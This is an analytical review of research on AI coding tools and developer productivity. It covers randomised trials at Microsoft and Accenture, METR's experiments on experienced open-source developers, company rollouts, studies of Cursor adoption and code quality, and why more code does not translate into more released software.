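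The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors and show the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well:

| Company | Developers | Change in pull requests among users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
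| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Of the three, the manufacturer is the most like an ordinary company, but its result is the least certain. The result is consistent with anything from a large decrease to more than a doubling.

The 26% also applies only to people who used the tool, and many ignored it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, the invited group completed only 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, which could easily be due to chance. On average, about 18% of the invited group used Copilot during those weeks. If the invitation had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole increase came from the users, at about 22% each (3.9 divided by 0.18). The 27% in the table comes from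 a similar calculation that gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. A manager who had bought licences for everyone and sent one email should therefore have expected an increase nearer 4% in the first months.

Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among recent hires and 13% among longer-serving staff, and by 40% in junior grades and 7% in senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found the same pattern for juniors but contradictory results for seniors, who gained less in some studies, gained nothing in others and got slower in at least one.

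The effect on quality varied by company. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, developers compiled their code nearly twice as often, but the success rate fell by 17%, perhaps because they were accepting suggestions and compiling to test them.

Accenture also began another trial but abandoned it when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The available data suggest that Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, though with a very large margin of error. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

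Laboratory experiments, in which everyone does the same set task, have often found larger effects. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot needed 56% less time to write a simple web server. That is an easy test for AI, because its training data contain many simple web servers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues found that developers at Google needed 21% less time with AI on a task closer to real work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that most such experiments found positive effects, while a few found no significant difference.

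### METR's first trial: slower with AI

The number of pull requests can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI on it.

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, none meant to take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which could already work as an agent. The developers recorded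 their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on reviewers' corrections.

The developers in METR's experiment completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, which METR adjusted because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

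The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, the figures look like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) estimates that the work took about 56% longer than the developers had forecast. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

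The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they knew which tasks would be long and were wrong only about how AI would affect those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for taking less time. The trial is small, but Wittig and colleagues also found that studies relying on people's impressions were more positive about AI than studies that measured results. That doesn't mean that everyone who reports a gain is slower.

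### Why it might have happened, and where it applies

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and old, averaging over a million lines of code and ten years of age. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-serving contributors have.

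Evidence for some popular explanations for the slowdown was weak. Developers spent only 4% of the time waiting for the AI. Those who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. METR warns against relying on any single cause, since 16 people are too few to separate the possible causes.

Some of these conditions also exist in ordinary companies. The wholesaler's old invoicing system has rules that nobody wrote down, and the person who has maintained it for 15 years resembles METR's volunteers. A new colleague who doesn't know the code and has to repair it while that person is on holiday could gain much more from an AI that can read the whole system quickly. The open-source projects also had very strict standards for documentation, tests and style, so developers could still face hours of tidying up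 after an AI got the main logic right. Few internal business systems have to meet such strict standards. Becker and colleagues think their result is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

The result also concerns tools from early 2025. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he could believe AI had slowed him down then, but found this much harder to believe of the models released just months later. He also admitted keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, a minor problem in the first trial that became serious in the next.

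### The late-2025 repeat

METR started again in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including some smaller and newer ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results together with a warning that they were unreliable:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
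|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some readers reported this as proof of an 18% productivity boost, but METR did not conclude that, as Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research*. Both confidence intervals for the repeat include zero. The 18% also comes from only ten of the original 16 developers, so the change from slower to faster may partly reflect who came back.

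Four problems make the estimates hard to interpret, and they began before the first coin toss.

More developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The study is therefore missing the people who expect the most from AI and may gain the most from it.

The pay was also lower, at $50 an hour instead of $150. A developer who finds working without AI tedious might do it for $150 but not for $50, so the cut probably led more of the keenest AI users to decline to take part. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the lower pay, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

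Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 1.8 hours and the other four to half an hour. She can't bear the thought of doing those four by hand, so she keeps them out of the trial:

| Tasks | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
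|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 12.8 hours | 36% |
| The six she submits | 12 hours | 10.8 hours | 10% |

The trial finds a saving of 10%, but the true figure for her work is 36%. Randomly deciding whether AI is allowed on each submitted task doesn't correct this error, and neither would adding a thousand developers who choose tasks in the same way. Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which AI was banned, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the slowest of these tasks, the trial underestimates how long the work takes without AI.

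Running agents in parallel with other work also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on something else while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the result. She could honestly report that the task took 20 minutes or an hour, and her choice could determine whether the agent appears to have saved a lot of time or none.

METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved, and believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The estimates do seem too low, since refusals and withheld tasks both hide large savings, but by how much is unknown. Even if the new developers' true time saving had been five times the 4% estimate, they would have worked 1.25x as fast, far below the 3x in METR's survey.

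### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to test whether some tasks and people gained more than others. Over the whole sample, AI cut the time by 6%. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI helps, which supports METR's fear that the withheld tasks were the ones with the most to gain.

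The largest estimated time saving for any developer was 25%. If half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose the assumptions, including the one-hour threshold, to give a high figure, and didn't calculate how uncertain the results were. The true saving could still exceed 20%, because developers who refuse to work without AI may save more time than any who agreed to.

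### Trials with 2026 tools

Published trials of current agents inside ordinary companies are rare, and the most detailed one found no benefit. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports a trial at AKE Technologies, a small German firm that programs industrial robots for manufacturers. Four engineers, each with at least seven years' experience, did six typical tasks a day on two days eight weeks apart. They used an agent for half the tasks each day, and swapped halves on the second day so that each engineer would do every type of task with and without one. One engineer missed the second day.

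| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time, first day | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Finished in time, second day | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average rating for function (1–5), first day | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average rating for function (1–5), second day | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Breaches of coding standards, first day | 25 | 11 |
| Breaches of coding standards, second day | 16 | 15 |

The agent matched or beat manual work only when generating many nearly identical robot movements. Its first answers were often a good start, but the engineers then asked it to make every small change, down to adding a comma. It kept rewriting large parts of the code and lost track of what already worked. It also couldn't see the simulation the engineers use to check how a robot moves.

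The engineers used Claude Code, but customers' data had to stay in the building, so the tool ran on the firm's own server with GPT-OSS 120B, a freely available model much weaker than the ones Anthropic sells. Four people are too few for general conclusions, and the team leader who rated the work knew which solutions came from the agent. Still, confidential data, a niche programming language and staff who are new to agents are common in manufacturing, and a trial at a software company would miss all of them. The engineers' wish to use AI at work remained high, at 4.3 out of 5 after the second day, so enthusiasm again did not match results.

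Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a far larger trial in August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, but have not yet published results. They randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company for a one-day experiment and expected about 5,000 to turn up. Some got no AI, some got Copilot with a small Claude model, and some got Copilot with larger Claude models as well. All did the same 14 programming tasks, based on one of the company's internal applications, and hidden tests marked their code. For half of the day they were given exact specifications, and for the other half they got the requirements through interviews with a colleague who doesn't program. The results could show how much of AI's advantage remains when someone first has to work out what the customer wants, as at the wholesaler.

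The design also avoids several of METR's problems. The company removed everyone's AI tools without warning, and participants learned which group they were in only on the day, so they couldn't stay away to avoid the control group. They also couldn't withhold tasks. But the researchers had dropped any task that the strongest model, given the written specification, could solve on its first attempt. That makes sense for studying human skill, but it excludes the tasks on which agents save the most time.

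Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) tested the effect of giving people AI rather than banning it. From March 2026, the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not been using coding agents. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers later.

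The same study shows a selection effect. Researchers who had chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who hadn't, even though being given one at random didn't lead to more papers.

Developers who work faster with AI can also learn less. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, AI help lowered comprehension scores, except among people who used it to get explanations instead of delegating the work. A company may not notice that nobody understands the code until something breaks.

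### What a trial can still show

Even the Microsoft trial of 2022–23 ended early, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them. Most developers now use agents every week, so a trial that banned AI for months would mostly attract people who don't much like using it. Researchers still have several options.

METR is considering brief, intensive experiments that would ban AI for less time and pay developers more. It is also considering fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Both would reduce the selection effects, but researchers would learn little from a day of set tasks about a month of ordinary work, with its meetings and unclear requests. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join.

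Another option is to randomise an offer, as Anthropic did, and let everyone else work as they like, so nobody has to give anything up. But the result applies only to people whose behaviour the offer changes, and by late 2026 the developers who still don't use agents may be an unusual group.

Trials can also compare one kind of AI with another. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. Developers who would refuse to work without AI might accept random assignment to one of two good agents, or to an agent with or without training. Such a trial can't measure the total value of agents, but the comparison is more useful to a company that has already bought them.

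The wholesaler would struggle to run such an experiment alone. Suppose it trained 25 of its 50 developers, chosen at random, and the standard deviation of the developers' monthly output was 60% of the average. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to a third between the two groups, and a real gain of 20% might go unnoticed. Comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output would help, as would pooling results with other firms. But even with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, Cui and colleagues could narrow their estimate of the gain only to between 6% and 46%.

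## Company rollouts and before-and-after studies

A company that can't run a randomised trial can still compare its developers' output before and after it gives them a tool. Microsoft did this in early 2026 and estimated that engineers who took up command-line agents early merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted all four months of the study. In open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor about a year earlier, output jumped and then fell back within three months, while the code stayed harder to understand.

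### Who tried the agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's engineers could use Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's agent, and some divisions and individuals also had Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft announced that most of them would lose access to Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI.

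To find out who tries a new agent, the researchers looked only at engineers who had no access to Claude Code and hadn't used Copilot CLI before. Colleagues' behaviour was the strongest predictor. Each row compares engineers with similar ones for whom the figure was zero:

| Engineers for whom | Odds of trying it in a given week | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager used it | +216% | +66% |
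| Their own manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of their regular code-review partners used it | +54% | A similar rise |
| Copilot in the editor had been in use on over 60 days of the past 13 weeks | +83% | −12% to −15% |
| Pull requests had averaged two or more a week | +34% | +31% |

These are percentage changes in odds, which are larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If 5% of engineers with no such colleagues tried the agent in a given week, odds 216% higher would correspond to about 14% trying it. Length of service barely mattered, and junior engineers were slightly less likely than mid-level ones to try it.

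Engineers may have copied their colleagues, but similar people also tend to work together, and a manager who uses an agent may tell the team to use it too. The data can't separate these explanations. Murphy-Hill and colleagues still advise companies to make agent use visible, and companies would lose little by doing so even if copying isn't the cause.

### How the researchers estimated the 24%

To limit selection effects, the researchers predicted what early adopters would have done without the agents, rather than comparing them directly with their coworkers. They started with engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before. For comparison, they took equally active engineers who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.

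A statistical model, fitted to the 461 days before the rollout, then related the adopters' output to those ten averages. It used the same averages to predict the adopters' output over the 115 days afterwards. Suppose adopters had usually merged 1.25 times as many requests as the others before the rollout. If the others merged 0.40 a day in March, the model would predict 0.50 for the adopters. If the adopters merged 0.62, the estimated gain would be 24%.

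The overall gain had a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. Holidays and company-wide slow periods affect both groups, so they don't distort the estimate.

As a placebo check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the adopters had not been pulling ahead in the autumn. The check can't detect anything that affected mainly adopters from January onwards, such as a product launch.

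The comparison group also has a weakness that the placebo wouldn't reveal. It contains people who hadn't tried an agent by the end of April, and someone who stopped programming in February, perhaps after changing jobs, had little reason to try one. Such people would lower the predicted output and make the agents look better. Early adopters who stopped programming also stayed in their group, but the adopter group wasn't selected in a way that favored such people.

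The 24% estimate is for adding a command-line agent to existing AI tools, not for using AI compared with having none. Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot in their editors for years, and it included an agent mode.

All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, owns GitHub and encourages its staff to use AI. They disclose this and acknowledge that it may have influenced their choices. They also used AI to write the analysis code and a first draft of the paper.

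### Days of use and the choice of tool

The researchers also found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people, such as skill, but not for other differences between one person's weeks.

If an engineer opens the agent every working day and merges one pull request a day whether or not the agent helps, a full week has five days of use and five merges, while a week with two days of holiday has three of each. Output would rise steeply with use even though the agent had no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the link between use and output as an association, although they cite an earlier analysis of Copilot that adjusted for effort and still found gains.

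Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, merged requests were 25% higher in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% higher in weeks with Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. They suggest that engineers used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. The analysis also counted a week with one day of use the same as a week with five, so Copilot CLI would look better if its users used it on more days each week. Access to Claude Code also depended partly on an engineer's division. These results aren't enough for another company to choose between the products.

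### Cursor and agents in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 projects that had similar histories and the same main programming language but no such file, then compared how the two groups changed. For example, if Cursor projects went from 50 to 70 commits a month while the matched projects went from 50 to 60, the estimated effect of Cursor would be ten extra commits a month.

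Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Lines added grew several-fold at first and then also fell back. The number of warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems, stayed higher throughout. So did SonarQube's score for how hard the code is to follow, which rises with, for example, nested conditions.

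In January 2026, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used nearly the same method on projects that had received at least ten pull requests from agents. They separated projects with no sign of an AI editor from those that had used one before their first agent request:

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
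| Projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted agents without first using an AI editor still had higher output six months later. In projects that had used an AI editor first, commits rose briefly but were about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents add little once a project has already made the easy gains from AI.

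That conclusion may be too strong. The group with earlier AI editors had only 73 matched comparison projects, and the published standard error is consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise in commits. Complexity in that group was also already significantly higher two months before the first agent request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

He, Miller and colleagues found that most of the increase in warnings came from projects having more code, and bigger programs usually have more warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher after they adjusted for the size and pace of the projects. SonarQube's designers built the complexity score for code that people write and read. It may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, but it matters a good deal to a firm whose staff must still approve each change.

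### Why the gain lasted at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from the one for Cursor. The first is that they studied newer tools. This explanation is plausible, since most of the Cursor projects adopted Cursor before Claude Code was widely available. They also suggest that the average gain in a project shrinks as the tool spreads from enthusiasts to less interested colleagues, whereas their study followed the same people throughout.

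The second reason is weak. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so it had few colleagues to spread to. He, Miller and colleagues also found that the gain faded in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the commits.

They suggest that many volunteers were excited about Cursor at first, then got frustrated and gave up on it. The study would still count their projects as adopters. Output did remain higher in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor settings. That fits this account, but people also tend to edit settings in months when they are busy with the project. An engineer at Microsoft has more reason to persist, because a manager may be watching and the company runs training days on agents.

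Another proposed cause of the decline is that messy code slowed the projects down. The researchers estimate that code complexity rose by 42% and would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit, so messy code can explain only part of the decline.

Microsoft's study didn't measure complexity, so the same problem could be developing there undetected. It would probably take longer to appear, because three months of work with an agent can be a large part of the code in a project with a few hundred commits, but only a small part of a codebase built over decades. Newer tools and fewer people giving up on them seem the most likely explanations for the difference, but four months is too short to show the effect on maintenance.

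### Do written instructions protect the code?

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026) asked in *A Few Pages of Markdown* whether projects did better if they gave their agents written instructions, such as coding standards or rules about what not to change. They reused Agarwal and colleagues' data, so their results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without committed instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. Commits increased in both groups.

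The evidence for writing a few pages of rules is thin, though the advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. Chance alone would produce a gap in complexity this large nearly one time in five, going by the published standard errors. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use better models. Fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions in this comparison had committed them before the month they adopted agents, so some may have written them in response to problems.

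The same paper has rare data from private company code, covering 441 repositories at 27 commercial organisations that volunteered. Two-thirds had no usable AI instructions or settings by early 2026. Developers had never changed 74% of the existing files after first committing them. Companies that keep their rules in a wiki would look unprepared by this measure, but many firms had probably given their agents no written guidance.

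### Better models, no more merges

If newer tools explain Microsoft's lasting gain, better models should also help people who already use agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, from November 2026, tested this using the US government's 19-day ban on access to Claude Fable 5, which began on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard set of coding tasks.

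The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, that share fell by 0.9 points. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

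The share of requests merged was already about 94% before the upgrades, so it had almost no room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the request's author had merged it in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. These merges show that developers were satisfied with their own work, which is a much lower bar than review at a bank.

The weekly counts have no ceiling, but they compare only the week before an upgrade with the week after. This study could not detect a gain of 3% per upgrade, yet five such gains would compound to 16%. People may also need longer than a week to discover that they can hand over harder tasks. The result is a good reason not to expect a jump in output whenever a new model tops a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the progress from 2024 to 2026 made no difference.

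### What merged pull requests leave out

Most of these studies count merged requests or commits because the numbers are easy to collect. Here is how some of the work at the wholesaler from the earlier examples would appear in such a count:

| What a developer does | Merged requests | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the tax fix into three small requests | 3 instead of 1 | The same |
| Repairs a mistake the agent made last week | 1 | Only restores what worked before |
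| Builds a report that nobody opens | 1 | None |
| Learns from the finance department that a planned feature isn't needed | 0 | Saves two weeks |

Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that splitting work into small, frequent requests raises the count. But the count would understate the gain if agents made each request bigger. It also includes only requests merged within 28 days, so it misses a large change that takes two months to approve.

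Repairs to earlier mistakes can also inflate the count of merged pull requests. If a team's monthly total rises from 100 to 124 while repairs rise from 15 to 30, the total grows 24%, but pull requests for new work grow only 11%, from 85 to 94. Microsoft's researchers did not publish this breakdown, and they call software quality the most pressing open question.

### Figures from many companies

Surveys and logs from many firms might show whether Microsoft is unusual. The best-known source is DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how companies build and release software. Google sells AI models, coding tools and cloud services, so it benefits when companies adopt AI or decide they must modernise their systems first.

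The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. These are people's reports about their teams, not telemetry. More than 80% of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated (Google, *2025 state of ai assisted software development*, 2025).

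*DORA 2025* linked AI use to delivering more software, but "often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025), meaning that more releases failed or needed urgent repair. DORA's earlier research had also linked AI use to slower delivery, but TechTarget reported that this was no longer the case. The 2025 survey closed in July, before many respondents could have used agents for long.

Google Cloud (2025) found that teams gained from AI if they could change one part of a system without disturbing the rest and quickly learn whether the change worked. Teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes saw little or no benefit. The wholesaler has both problems, since its invoices and credit notes share code and its finance department takes a day to answer a question.

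CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code automatically, has data on 28 million automated runs. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, a second-hand summary, reports that average activity rose by 59% in a year, with most of the gain in the top 5% of teams. For the median team, activity on code still in development rose by 15%. Some of this activity may be repeated attempts, since an agent that fails a test and tries again sets off another run. CircleCI also has a reason to emphasise that companies struggle to release AI-written code. Even so, the gap between the average and the median shows how a few teams with very large gains can raise the average well above what most teams experience.

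Two other publishers, Faros and DX, sell software for measuring engineering teams, and they benefit when managers can't tell whether AI is helping. According to the title of Faros's 2025 report, assistants raised developers' output but not their companies' productivity. In their review, Wittig and colleagues list the report among the few studies that found more bugs after adoption. DX's *state of ai impact in engineering q2 report* sensibly separates AI measurement into utilisation, impact and cost, since a company can score well on utilisation and gain nothing.

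### 187 ways to measure productivity

Averaging all these results doesn't work because studies measure productivity in so many different ways. In a review published in November 2026, Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures of productivity, or something close to it, in 45 papers. A typical paper used about five.

Studies measured even "time to complete a task" in different ways. Some researchers timed people, others asked them to estimate a percentage, and others asked whether they agreed that they worked faster. A developer who disagrees with "AI improves my productivity" may mean that it makes no difference or that it slows her down. The time until a colleague approves a pull request also differs from the time until someone merges it, because an approved request can wait for days.

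Findings also depend on the type of measure. Among studies that set out to measure productivity, 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an outcome. Some include the accuracy of the AI's output, while others treat it as a condition that explains the outcome.

The studies in this section measure different things. Microsoft's 24% is a change in merged requests per person, Cursor's 3% is a change in commits per project, and the Fable 5 study mostly measures the share of requests that developers merged. All three could be correct for the same team in the same month. Readers can safely combine only the direction of the results, which usually show output rising and complexity getting worse.

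### One engineer in place of four

Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, is much closer to an ordinary company than Microsoft. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single engineer there built a digital signature service in August and September 2025. The bank had planned the job for four people over 18 weeks. The engineer finished in nine weeks, using one AI tool to turn business needs into requirements, another to draft detailed specifications, and two to write code. The engineer gave routine parts to an autonomous agent and closely supervised the work on business rules.

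Reviewers or automated checks would have caught many serious failures, since nothing could go live without passing its tests. One defect turned up before release and none afterwards. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code without structural changes.

The comparison is less reliable than the headline result suggests. One author was also the engineer, and the bank's data are confidential. The old team usually delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, so it would have needed 12 to 15 weeks for these five, not 18. The saving in calendar time is then 25% to 40% instead of half, which is still large given that one person did the work instead of four.

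The effort figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a 51% reduction, from 8.93 hours per unit of complexity to 2.2, but that would be a 75% reduction. At 2.2 hours each, the project's 890 units would have taken nearly 2,000 hours, far more than one person can work in nine weeks. The paper also gives the engineer's pace as 2.2 units per hour, so the 2.2 hours may be that rate with its units reversed.

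Their explanation of the gain is more useful than the numbers. They credit much of it to fewer handovers, because questions that used to need a meeting between specialists took minutes. Finished work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the bank's approval windows and accessibility checks, which hadn't changed. Most rework came from old systems whose behaviour nobody had written down. The engineer had worked at the bank for four years and could spot many of the resulting mistakes, which a newcomer might have missed.

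Vilas Boas and colleagues don't recommend one-person teams as a rule, because the project stops if that person falls ill or leaves. They suggest two engineers with part-time help from a product specialist, but haven't tested that arrangement.

### Would the wholesaler get 24%?

Microsoft's estimate is the best available for agents in everyday company work. An ordinary company could plausibly see a gain of that size among its keenest developers, but it shouldn't expect one across the whole department, because the 24% applies to active programmers who started using an agent in the first week. If the wholesaler's 50 developers had all been equally productive before, and the 22 who use agents weekly each merged 24% more, the department would merge about 11% more.

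The figure could be lower at other companies, because Microsoft makes one of the two agents, has specialists who can adapt it to the company's systems, and employs enough engineers for nearly everyone to have a colleague to copy. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cite two smaller before-and-after studies of earlier AI tools, one of 39 developers at a single company and one of three teams. Neither found a change in the number of commits, but both lacked a strong control group, so a seasonal lull could have hidden a gain.

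Other differences could push it higher. Models have improved since April 2026. The wholesaler's developers may have had no AI before, and would then gain from completion and chat as well as agents. In a department of 50, one enthusiast can show everyone in an afternoon what the agent does.

The wholesaler's old, tightly connected code is a bigger obstacle, and Microsoft's average doesn't show how agents perform on code like that. An agent may save a developer six hours on an invoicing fix that then waits three weeks for the next release. The developer can start other work sooner, but the customer doesn't get the corrected invoice any earlier.

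## How faster coding becomes economic value

Coding agents have increased the amount of code people write far more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool made 180% more commits than they otherwise would have, but only 30% more releases. People then have to use a release, and it has to raise sales or cut costs, before it earns anything or adds to national output. Some of the gain can be lost at each of these steps.

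### From lines of code to users

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which tool between 2022 and 2026. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the cumulative effects of adopting code completion, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work unattended:

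| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Their explanation is that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as reviewing changes, and that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code (C) and human work (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight, a stage's output is (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³) to the power −1/3. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, and raises output after a second stage of the same kind by only 10%.

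Counting releases probably overstates the loss. If the wholesaler releases its software every three weeks, a release with 30 fixes counts the same as one with ten. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what an ordinary company's developers write.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen on three of them and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. An internal tool has potential users within the company, but they may not want it either. Nobody at the wholesaler, for example, needed the dashboard of late deliveries.

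### Review, testing and waiting

Review is the best-documented obstacle between writing code and releasing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on agents, cites Google's finding that a developer spends about an hour getting an average change through review. An agent that writes the change faster doesn't shorten that hour unless it also responds to the reviewers' comments.

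A company can speed up code review by doing less of it. At the software company that He et al. studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, so the lighter review did no obvious damage. But developers also learn how the system works by reviewing each other's code, and a count of reversals doesn't measure the loss of that learning.

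Merged pull requests can also rise much faster than completed work. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026), a blog post, cites data from Faros in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time was 91% higher.

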